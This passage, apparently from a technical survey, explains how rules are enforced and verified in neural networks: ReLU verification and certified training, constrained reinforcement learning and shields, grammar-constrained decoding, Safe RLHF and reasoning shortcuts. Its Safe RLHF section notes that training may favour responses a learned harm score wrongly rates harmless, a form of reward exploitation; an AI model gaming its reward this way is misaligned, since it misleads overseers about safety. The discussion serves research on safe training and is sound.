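f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and the rule that the output must never exceed 1.5. Each ReLU unit is either off (its output is 0) or on (its output equals its input). The first unit is on throughout the region. If the second is off, x is at most 1 and the output is x. If it is on, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. Neither case exceeds 1.5, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs.

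Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. For the third rule, it made an average of 1,240 splits per network.

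Most current verifiers begin with bounds. In the small example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so f(x) lies between −1 and 2. This takes a single pass, but 2 is above 1.5, so it proves nothing. The bound is loose because it combines the first unit's highest value, at x = 2, with the second unit's lowest, which occurs only when x is at most 1. Splitting the region tightens it:

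| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Upper bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |

None of the bounds on the three pieces exceeds 1.5, so together they prove the rule. This procedure is called branch and bound. The winning verifier in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) bounds each unit by linear functions of the input, which are tighter than fixed intervals. It can also split on the state of a unit.

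Computing bounds without splitting is much faster but often fails to prove the rule. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) compares this approximate method with an exact one on the third ACAS Xu rule. For one network, the exact method proved the rule in about half an hour, while the approximate method stopped after about half a minute without a proof. For another, both methods proved the rule, the exact one in about four minutes and the approximate one in about 13 seconds.

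### Why the running time grows

A larger region leaves more units that can be either on or off, so the verifier has more cases to examine. Katz and colleagues timed proofs for regions of different sizes around one input to an ACAS Xu network. Proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, 1,331 seconds for 0.05, and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for 0.1.

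Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove the third rule, which covers a small region, for all 42 networks to which the rule applied. The first rule covers a much larger region. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a rule that covered almost every possible encounter. It found a real violation of the eighth rule. Simulations had also revealed this violation, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. Rules that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity, are even harder to prove because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once.

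Verifiers can also make mistakes. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its proofs are not fully guaranteed because of rounding. The 2026 competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its tasks contain violations hidden on purpose. These checks matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. One team used an AI coding agent to build its verifier in two months and came second.

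Even a sound proof shows only that the network follows the rule as written. At the speeds in the third ACAS Xu rule, the two aircraft close the gap in less than a second. Advising a strong turn at that point may not prevent a collision, because the turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second.

### Verified rates in 2026

Flinkow and colleagues attacked and then verified the networks in their 2026 study of Quantitative Linear Logic. In one experiment, the correct digit must still have the highest score when each MNIST pixel changes by up to 0.2. They attacked each network twice, first with the rule loss used to train it and then with the loss from Quantitative Linear Logic. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation for the proof results.

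| Training | Accuracy | Survived own attack | Survived second attack | Proved | Unresolved after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6% | 92.3–94.7% | 0.2–0.3% | 0% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's scheme | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% ± 21.6 | 26.4% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% ± 23.2 | 30.0% |

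The networks trained with fuzzy logic seemed the safest under an attack that used their own training loss, but the second attack found violations in nearly all of them and the verifier proved none of their cases. The probable cause is that the loss in DL2 and the fuzzy logics is flat wherever the rule holds. A search that starts at a point that satisfies the rule then has no gradient to follow, so both training and an attack with the same loss miss nearby violations. In Quantitative Linear Logic, the value keeps falling as the rule holds by a wider margin, so the gradient still leads towards the boundary where the rule starts to fail.

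Results on a simpler rule support this explanation. The rule required only that the correct digit's score stay above a threshold, so it did not use the operations for "and" and "or". Quantitative Linear Logic and the scheme by Varnai and Dimarogonas, which both keep a slope where the rule holds, each reached a verified rate of 93.4%, compared with 24.2% for DL2.

Results varied widely between runs. DL2's average of 10.4% had a standard deviation of 21.6, which is possible only if almost all of the average came from one of the five runs. For Quantitative Linear Logic, the verifier proved compliance in 46% of cases and about 68% survived attack, so the true rate is probably between the two. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the verifier proved 88.2% of cases for the same networks. On the dice pictures, where the network had to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, the verified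 rate was 14.7% with Quantitative Linear Logic and 6.2% with ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs.

These networks are tiny, with 4 and 8 channels in their two convolutional layers, yet verifying all of them took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four. The verified rates are shares of test images, and each proof covers only small changes to one image, with no guarantee for a new one.

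### Training on provable bounds

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the rule loss, computed by a verifier, instead of searching for violations. Because the true loss can't exceed this bound, lowering it also limits the worst case. A search can miss the worst violation and so underestimate the loss.

For the small network above, the upper bound over the whole region is 2, which exceeds the limit by 0.5. Training could remove this excess by multiplying the first unit's output by 0.75. The bound would fall to 1.5, which would prove the rule in one pass. But the output at x = 2 would also fall, from 1 to 0.5, even though the original network already satisfied the rule. Loose bounds can therefore reduce accuracy. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a better solution because it computes the same function as the original and has an upper bound of 1. Certified training works best when it finds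 networks like this one, which are easy to bound and no less accurate.

If the rule concerns one fixed region, the bounds alone can provide the proof. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers for systems with random disturbances. It divides the region into cells, and its loss adds up the violations that the bounds allow in each cell. A loss of zero guarantees the property for every input in the region, not just sampled ones. Finer cells give tighter bounds. With the three pieces in the table above, the original small network already has a loss of zero.

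Image classifiers need a new proof for each image. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with recent certified methods on small colour photographs. The largest permitted change is given in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
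| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the semantic-loss experiments was 91.0% accurate, so protecting against changes of 8 levels, which people would barely notice, reduces accuracy by about a third. In the first pair of rows, the wide network has the lower proved share, but so many cases are unresolved that it might be the more robust of the two.

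Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that progress on larger changes had stalled. For changes of 8 levels, the original 2019 method of training on interval bounds still gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and proved robustness once properly tuned. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images always gave worse results, so published figures overstate how well these methods work on new data. Verifying the best CIFAR-10 networks from two newer methods took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

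### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The tools could not necessarily prove every rule they were given for it. The 18 tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, and changing only a few pixels leaves far fewer units uncertain.

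The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters because their designers removed layers and other components to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For text, the verifiers check a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that works on numerical summaries of sentences. The proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces those summaries.

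## Rules on sequences of actions and on generated text

Verifiers usually prove rules that apply to one output at a time. But a robot or a language model produces a sequence of outputs, and each step affects what can come next, so a move that breaks no rule can still lead to a position where every possible next move breaks one. Designers either limit the average total violation per sequence or enforce a rule at every step.

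### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which chooses an action in each state, by trial and error. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, never negative, and a budget d. If R is the total reward of an episode (one run from start to finish) and C is its total cost, the problem is

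maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. With a multiplier λ, training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

Because the constraint limits average cost, individual episodes can go far over budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would produce the same multiplier update.

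Setting the budget to zero would close this gap in theory, because non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. But the average cost could then never drop below the budget, so the multiplier could never fall and would grow with every violation, however rare.

Violations also occur during training, because the multiplier rises only after they push the average cost over budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against treating the method as a safety filter and notes that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training.

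Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and measured the episodes with the highest cost. In the navigation task below, an episode's cost is the number of violations over up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25 per episode.

| Training method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
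| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the average limit, but it earned about a ninth of the best method's reward, and its worst episodes still reached more than five times the limit. The other four methods exceeded the limit even on average, so their results mainly show that training failed to solve the constrained problem. Only CPO's results show that a method can meet the limit on average and still have episodes far above it.

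Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraints on the navigation task, including limits on the worst 10% of episodes, but the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. Safe episodes with high reward were common in the running tasks and rare in navigation, which may explain the difference.

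### Shields

A shield enforces a rule at every step by blocking actions. Computing one requires a temporal rule, which states what must always or never happen, and a model of the states that each action can lead to. Suppose a robot has to cross this grid without ever entering the pit:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor | floor | goal |
| B | start | floor | belt → | belt → | pit |

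The robot can stay put or move one cell in any of the four directions, but a belt carries it one cell to the right whatever it does. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal.

The program starts with the set of all cells except the pit. It then removes each cell where every action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass removes B4, whose belt leads into the pit. The second removes B3, whose belt leads to B4. The third removes nothing, so the robot can stay safe indefinitely from any of the seven remaining cells. The shield blocks the actions that lead out of this set: right from B2, and down from A3 or A4. A simpler filter that checked only whether the next cell was the pit would let the robot step from B2 onto the belt, where it could no longer be kept out of the pit.

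*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply a shield. The shield can offer the policy only permitted actions, or it can replace any forbidden action the policy chooses. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias learning because the robot carries out a different action from the one the agent chose.

When outcomes are random, a shield that blocks every action that could lead to a violation may leave the agent almost no actions. A probabilistic shield instead blocks only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. An action's risk is the probability that the agent eventually breaks the rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

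Such a threshold does not cap the risk of a whole episode. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each step would have a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 steps. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their shield does not account for the risk already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

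### More states and imperfect sensors

The grid has ten states if only the robot's position matters. A second robot raises the number to 100, and a battery with 20 charge levels raises it to 2,000. A rule such as "after an alarm, stay out of row B until the reset" doubles that, because each state must also record whether an alarm is active. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state explicitly, which they say restricts it to small problems. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, but that takes skill and a separate analysis for each problem.

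The growth is much faster if the robot cannot observe its exact state, because the shield then has to track the set of cells where the robot might be. Ten cells have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and a grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into regions and computes a shield for each. A quarter of the 64-cell grid has only 65,535 non-empty subsets, not counting the neighbouring cells that each region must include so that the robot can cross safely. The paper reports that this method kept agents safe in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

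A correctly computed shield can still fail if it relies on wrong information about the robot's position or surroundings. Suppose the robot is in B2 but its sensors place it in A2. Moving right from A2 is safe, so the shield permits the move, and the robot rolls along the belts into the pit. The same happens if the model lists the belts as ordinary floor. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

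### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two grid worlds and averaged results over five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal across slippery tiles beside lava. It had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. In the second, it had to avoid a patrolling opponent.

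| Environment | Shield | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Risk threshold 1% or 0.1% | High early in training | Few |
| Lava | None | Reasonable by the end | Continued throughout training |
| Opponent | No risk allowed | Rose quickly | The agent persistently avoided capture |
| Opponent | None | Stayed low | Captures kept increasing |

The paper plots these results as curves and does not report computing times. It does say that calculating the risks can take a lot of computation, so the software calculates them once, before training, and stores them.

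The comparison favours the shield, which had a complete and correct model of the environment, while the unshielded agent had to learn the dangers by encountering them. The software generated the model directly from the environment, so perception errors could not affect it. Pranger and Könighofer did not compare the shield with a multiplier method. Their results show how much a good model helps, but an engineer working with a real robot would first have to build that model.

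Brorholt and colleagues' method requires less advance knowledge. The designer must know which transitions are possible, but the method estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it. The cautious shield is safer, but it may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the cautious approach and proves that its shields are safe with high confidence. The agents earned more reward as the number of samples increased.

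### Blocking tokens in generated text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. A single missing bracket can prevent another program from reading the result. The most common format for such exchanges is JSON, which labels each piece of data with a field name. Developers describe the fields they require in a schema.

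Grammar-constrained decoding works like a shield for text. The state is the text so far, and the safe set contains every partial text that can be completed into valid text. At each step, a parser finds the tokens that keep the text in this set. The program masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The finished text always has the required format, unless the model reaches a length limit first.

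Masking can distort the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without a mask, text that starts with A is valid in 1% of cases, and text that starts with B is always valid.

| First token | Model's probability | Probability of both starting this way and being valid | Correct share of valid texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
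| A | 90% | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 92% | 10% |

To get the correct share, divide each entry in the third column by their total, 10.9%. Masking leaves the first choice unchanged, because both tokens can still lead to valid text. After A, masking forces the model into a continuation that it gave a probability of only 1%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the problem as committing to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are errors.

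A semantic probabilistic layer avoids this distortion by adding up the probabilities of all permitted outputs, but there are far too many possible texts for that. A program could instead generate complete texts without a mask and discard the invalid ones until it produced a valid one. This would produce valid texts in exactly the right proportions and take about nine attempts on average here, but it could take millions for a strict format that the model rarely produces without a mask.

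### The effect on speed

Masking can slow generation down or speed it up, depending on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several programs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On schemas for calling functions, the median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints, 30.0 with llama.cpp, 30.3 with Outlines and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by inserting text without running the model when the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

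Preparation time matters for AI agents because the tools they can call may change with every request, and the permitted formats change with them. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut this time from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10 by reusing parts that different formats share. The total response time was within 6% of that of unconstrained generation.

The guarantee also depends on how much of a schema the software supports. Geng and colleagues tested six programs on about 10,000 real-world schemas, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial services accepted fewer schemas than the open-source programs, but their output almost always conformed to the schemas they accepted.

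### Does masking make answers worse?

An answer can have a valid format and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies the main danger in small models as a wrong answer in a valid schema, which a program may process without raising an error. Researchers disagree about whether masking itself causes such errors.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, argue that it does. They measure the distortion at each step as −ln α, where α is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens. If α is 0.01, as it could be after A in the example, the distortion is 4.6. A model that would otherwise begin with a sentence may give very little probability to the opening bracket of a JSON object, and a strict format can force many such unlikely tokens in a row. The researchers therefore let the model write a draft without the mask, then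 apply the mask while it copies the result into the required format. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

A draft also lets the model reason before it gives its final answer, which could explain much of the gain. In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. With masking alone, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and with a draft it gave the correct answer, 14. The format had a field only for the final answer, so the model could not write down the remaining step.

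*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separately measured the effects of asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it by masking, using six models with downloadable weights. Asking alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Writing a free answer first and reformatting it afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics problems when masking forced it to write in XML format.

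*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the required format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask required exactly four letters. Dictating how the model reasoned was less reliable. Forcing it to begin with a standard phrase about thinking step by step generally helped, but lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

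Nguyen and colleagues also proved that masking an answer cannot make the correct one less likely if the reasoning before it stays the same and the correct answer fits the format. The distortion can still occur under these conditions. Suppose B leads only to the correct answer. The model then gives that answer 10% of the time with or without a mask, whereas correct conditioning would give it 92% of the time. The proof does not apply when the mask also covers the reasoning.

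The measurements suggest that most of the reported loss comes from making a model reason inside a rigid format. Masking adds a smaller loss in some models and none in others, and it can help if the rules fit the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints matching the target programming language helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

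### Correcting the distortion

The ideal correction multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the probability that the finished text will be valid if it continues with that token. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the correct probabilities of 8% and 92%.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to estimate the second factor. They generate 1,000 texts without a mask, label each as valid or invalid, and fit the estimator to the parser's state and the next token. Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar. The table compares a simple logistic-regression version of their method to plain masking and to ASAp, which improves its estimates as it generates more texts.

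| Method | Seconds per text, logic formulas | Seconds per text, database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 2.97 | 3.86 |
| Learned correction | 2.52 | 4.78 |
| ASAp | 16.62 | 80.44 |

The learned correction came closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12 of 14 grammars for logic formulas and on three of four database queries. It was sometimes faster than masking, probably because it avoided beginnings that force long endings. ASAp was capped at 100 samples per grammar, which may have been too few for its estimates to stabilize. The study measured closeness to the model's own probabilities for valid texts, so it does not show that more answers were correct.

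*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method generates many texts in parallel and gives each a weight. Suppose 100 texts follow the model's preferences, so that 90 start with A and 10 with B. If the mask then leaves only 1% of the probability after A, each text that began with A gets a weight of 0.01. Those 90 texts together weigh 0.9 and the 10 that began with B weigh 10, so A's share is again 8%. Generating so many texts takes a lot of computation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) reduces the number by using a simpler model of the text to look ahead, and also guarantees a valid ending within a length limit.

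Another option is to train the language model with the mask in place. *GrammarRL* (2026) generates texts under the mask, scores each complete text and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to avoid beginnings that the mask would force into low-scoring texts.

### Training language models under constraints

A mask can enforce a format, but it can't block all harmful advice because no grammar describes all of it, so developers usually train models to avoid it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. That network's score is the reward used to train the language model. When the most helpful response is also harmful, a single score has to trade helpfulness off against harmlessness.

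Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two aims in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators judged helpfulness and harm independently, and two networks learned to predict the judgments. For a prompt x and a response y, the first network gives a helpfulness score R(x, y), and the second gives a harm score C(x, y), which is positive for responses it rates as harmful. Training then solves

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ limit

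One study treats training a language model to avoid harmful responses as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each episode is one response and a multiplier adjusts the weight of the harm score. After three rounds of training a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53% to under 3%, according to human evaluators.

Harm scores can be negative, so harmless responses can offset a harmful one in the average. For example, scores of −2, −2 and 3 satisfy a limit of zero on the average. A learned score is also not an explicit rule. The limit on C is precise, but C is a network's estimate of what annotators would say, and it can be wrong about requests unlike those they judged. Training may even favour responses that C wrongly rates as harmless, because they satisfy the constraint while earning a high reward. Even a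 proof that C never exceeded the limit would not show that the responses were harmless.

Rules about logical consistency are explicit. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.9 to "yes" when asked whether an albatross is a bird, but only 0.4 when asked whether it is an animal. The rule "every bird is an animal" fails if the first answer is yes and the second is no. If the answers are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the rule holds with probability 0.46. The semantic loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, and training can reduce it like any other rule penalty. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari fine-tuned language models with a loss of this kind on a limited set of facts and rules. The models then gave fewer contradictory answers, including on some related facts outside the training set.

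As with the traffic light, a model can satisfy the rule with wrong answers, here by answering "no" to both questions, so the training data must include facts as well as rules. The constraint is also soft and covers only the answers to particular yes-or-no questions, so a model that answers both correctly can still contradict itself when it writes a paragraph about albatrosses.

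## How a model can satisfy a rule and still be wrong

A language model can satisfy the rule "every bird is an animal" by denying that an albatross is either. Labelled facts can prevent this, but many rules concern things that nobody has labelled. In a common design, a network recognises concepts in the input, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and fixed rules derive a decision from them. Usually only the decision is labelled in the training examples, because labelling every concept is expensive. The model can then learn a reasoning shortcut, which satisfies the rules but gives the concepts the wrong meaning.

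Marra and colleagues describe a network that receives three images of handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule on every example by labelling every digit 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, even though it then cannot tell one digit from another.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that represents pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance drives on when someone is in the road.

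The shortcut does no harm as long as people use only the car's decisions and the rules stay the same. But the car's explanation for stopping is still false. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on would not show that it stops for people, because that output stays off when a person is in the road.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into a decision. Training compares only decisions, so it accepts any mapping α for which

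β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended mapping, α(g) = g, is one solution, and every other solution is a shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used this condition to count the shortcuts in a task, assuming that each scene has definite concepts and that the network reports one definite answer. For the car, the count is short enough to do by hand:

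| True scene | Decision | Reports that give this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |

This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same four scenes would not rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 mappings fit them perfectly.

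The digit task has far fewer solutions if the network processes each image separately and the training data include every sum up to 9. Because 0 + 0 = 0, the digit the network reports for a 0 must equal twice itself, so it must be 0. If the network reports k for a 1, it must report 2k for a 2, 3k for a 3 and so on up to 9k for a 9. No digit exceeds 9, so k is 0 or 1, which leaves only the correct mapping and the one that reports 0 for every image.

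Separate processing would also solve the car's problem. If one network saw only the traffic light and another only the road, neither could react to the other's object, so only the intended mapping would fit. However, other software would first have to find the light and the people in the image, and it can make mistakes.

The ambiguity remains when a designer replaces a penalty with a hard constraint. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts can affect any method whose loss does not reflect the quality of the concepts. A designer can count the shortcuts before training, because this requires only the rules and the combinations of concepts in the data. But counting them is hard for large tasks. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the problem is #P-complete, so designers may have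 to settle for an estimate.

### Satisfying "if A then B" by switching off A

A rule of the form "if A then B" holds whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and gradient descent often leads straight to it. As in the shark-and-fish example, the product-logic loss is a(1 − b), where a and b are the network's outputs for A and B. Its derivatives are

with respect to a: 1 − b

with respect to b: −a

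Training therefore lowers a with a push of 1 − b and raises b with a push of a. When b is small, the push on a is strong. As a falls, the push on b weakens, and at a = 0 the rule is fully satisfied and b receives no push.

If training adjusted a and b directly in small steps, a² − (1 − b)² would stay constant, so a would reach 0 before b reached 1 whenever a + b started below 1. Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the loss would fall to zero when b was only 0.15. Semantic loss multiplies the pushes on a and b by the same factor, so it leads to the same end point. In a real network, the sigmoid makes the initial imbalance even larger, and the push on A's logit starts out 50 times as strong as the push on B's.

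### Measuring concepts and rules separately

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested whether a network could learn to recognize a digit from a rule, without labels for that digit. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule "if the image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6". Their method, MatLP, encodes the rules as a matrix and ties each network output to one logical statement.

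| Method | Accuracy on all digits | 6s recognised | Turned 6s not called 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4% | 0% | 33.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 60.5% | 7.8% | 99.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 0% | 93.7% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 0% | 98.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 97.7% | 35.0% |
| MatLP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 77.7% |

A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a good classifier should call it a 9. A high figure in the last column is therefore a sign that the network satisfied the rule by avoiding that answer. With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule every time by never calling these images 9s, and it recognised no 6s. MatLP also avoided calling them 9s in most cases, but it still learned to recognise 6s.

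Takemura and Inoue attribute MatLP's result to its direct link between outputs and statements. The link cannot be the whole explanation, because NeurASP also has one and failed, while the older DeepStochLog lacks one and did better than MatLP. When they repeated the test with a hidden 9 and with a second set of digit images, DeepStochLog recognised more of the hidden digits than MatLP in three of the four tests.

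The other experiment used only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums fix the labels for 0 and 1, but the network can satisfy them by classifying 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. MatLP and NeurASP both scored about 41%, which is the share of 0s and 1s in the test images, so they had probably learned one of the two wrong labelings.

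Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct mapping. NeurASP's accuracy then rose to 97.4%, but MatLP's rose to only 68.3%, and MatLP needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Training can therefore miss the correct mapping even when the task allows no shortcuts.

The other methods scored lower than any shortcut would. Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1% on the four sums, the same as a network that labels every image 0, and DeepProbLog scored 0.2%. A mapping that satisfied all four sums would get at least the 0s and 1s right, so these are failures of training or set-up and give little evidence of how prone each method is to shortcuts.

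*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from the same four sums. The paper's version of DeepProbLog got almost every sum right but had a concept F1 score of only 0.28, where 1 would mean every concept was right. On real dashcam images, all the methods compared made the right stop-or-go decision in about 77% of cases, while their concept scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. Even a network trained with labels for every concept scored only 0.46, so shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall.

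### Remedies and their prices

Labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the car example, labels for scenes with only a pedestrian reduce the 27 mappings to 9, adding labels for scenes with only a red light reduces them to 3, and adding labels for scenes with both leaves one. But a flexible network can get the labelled combinations right and the others wrong. In the worst case, every combination needs labels, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations.

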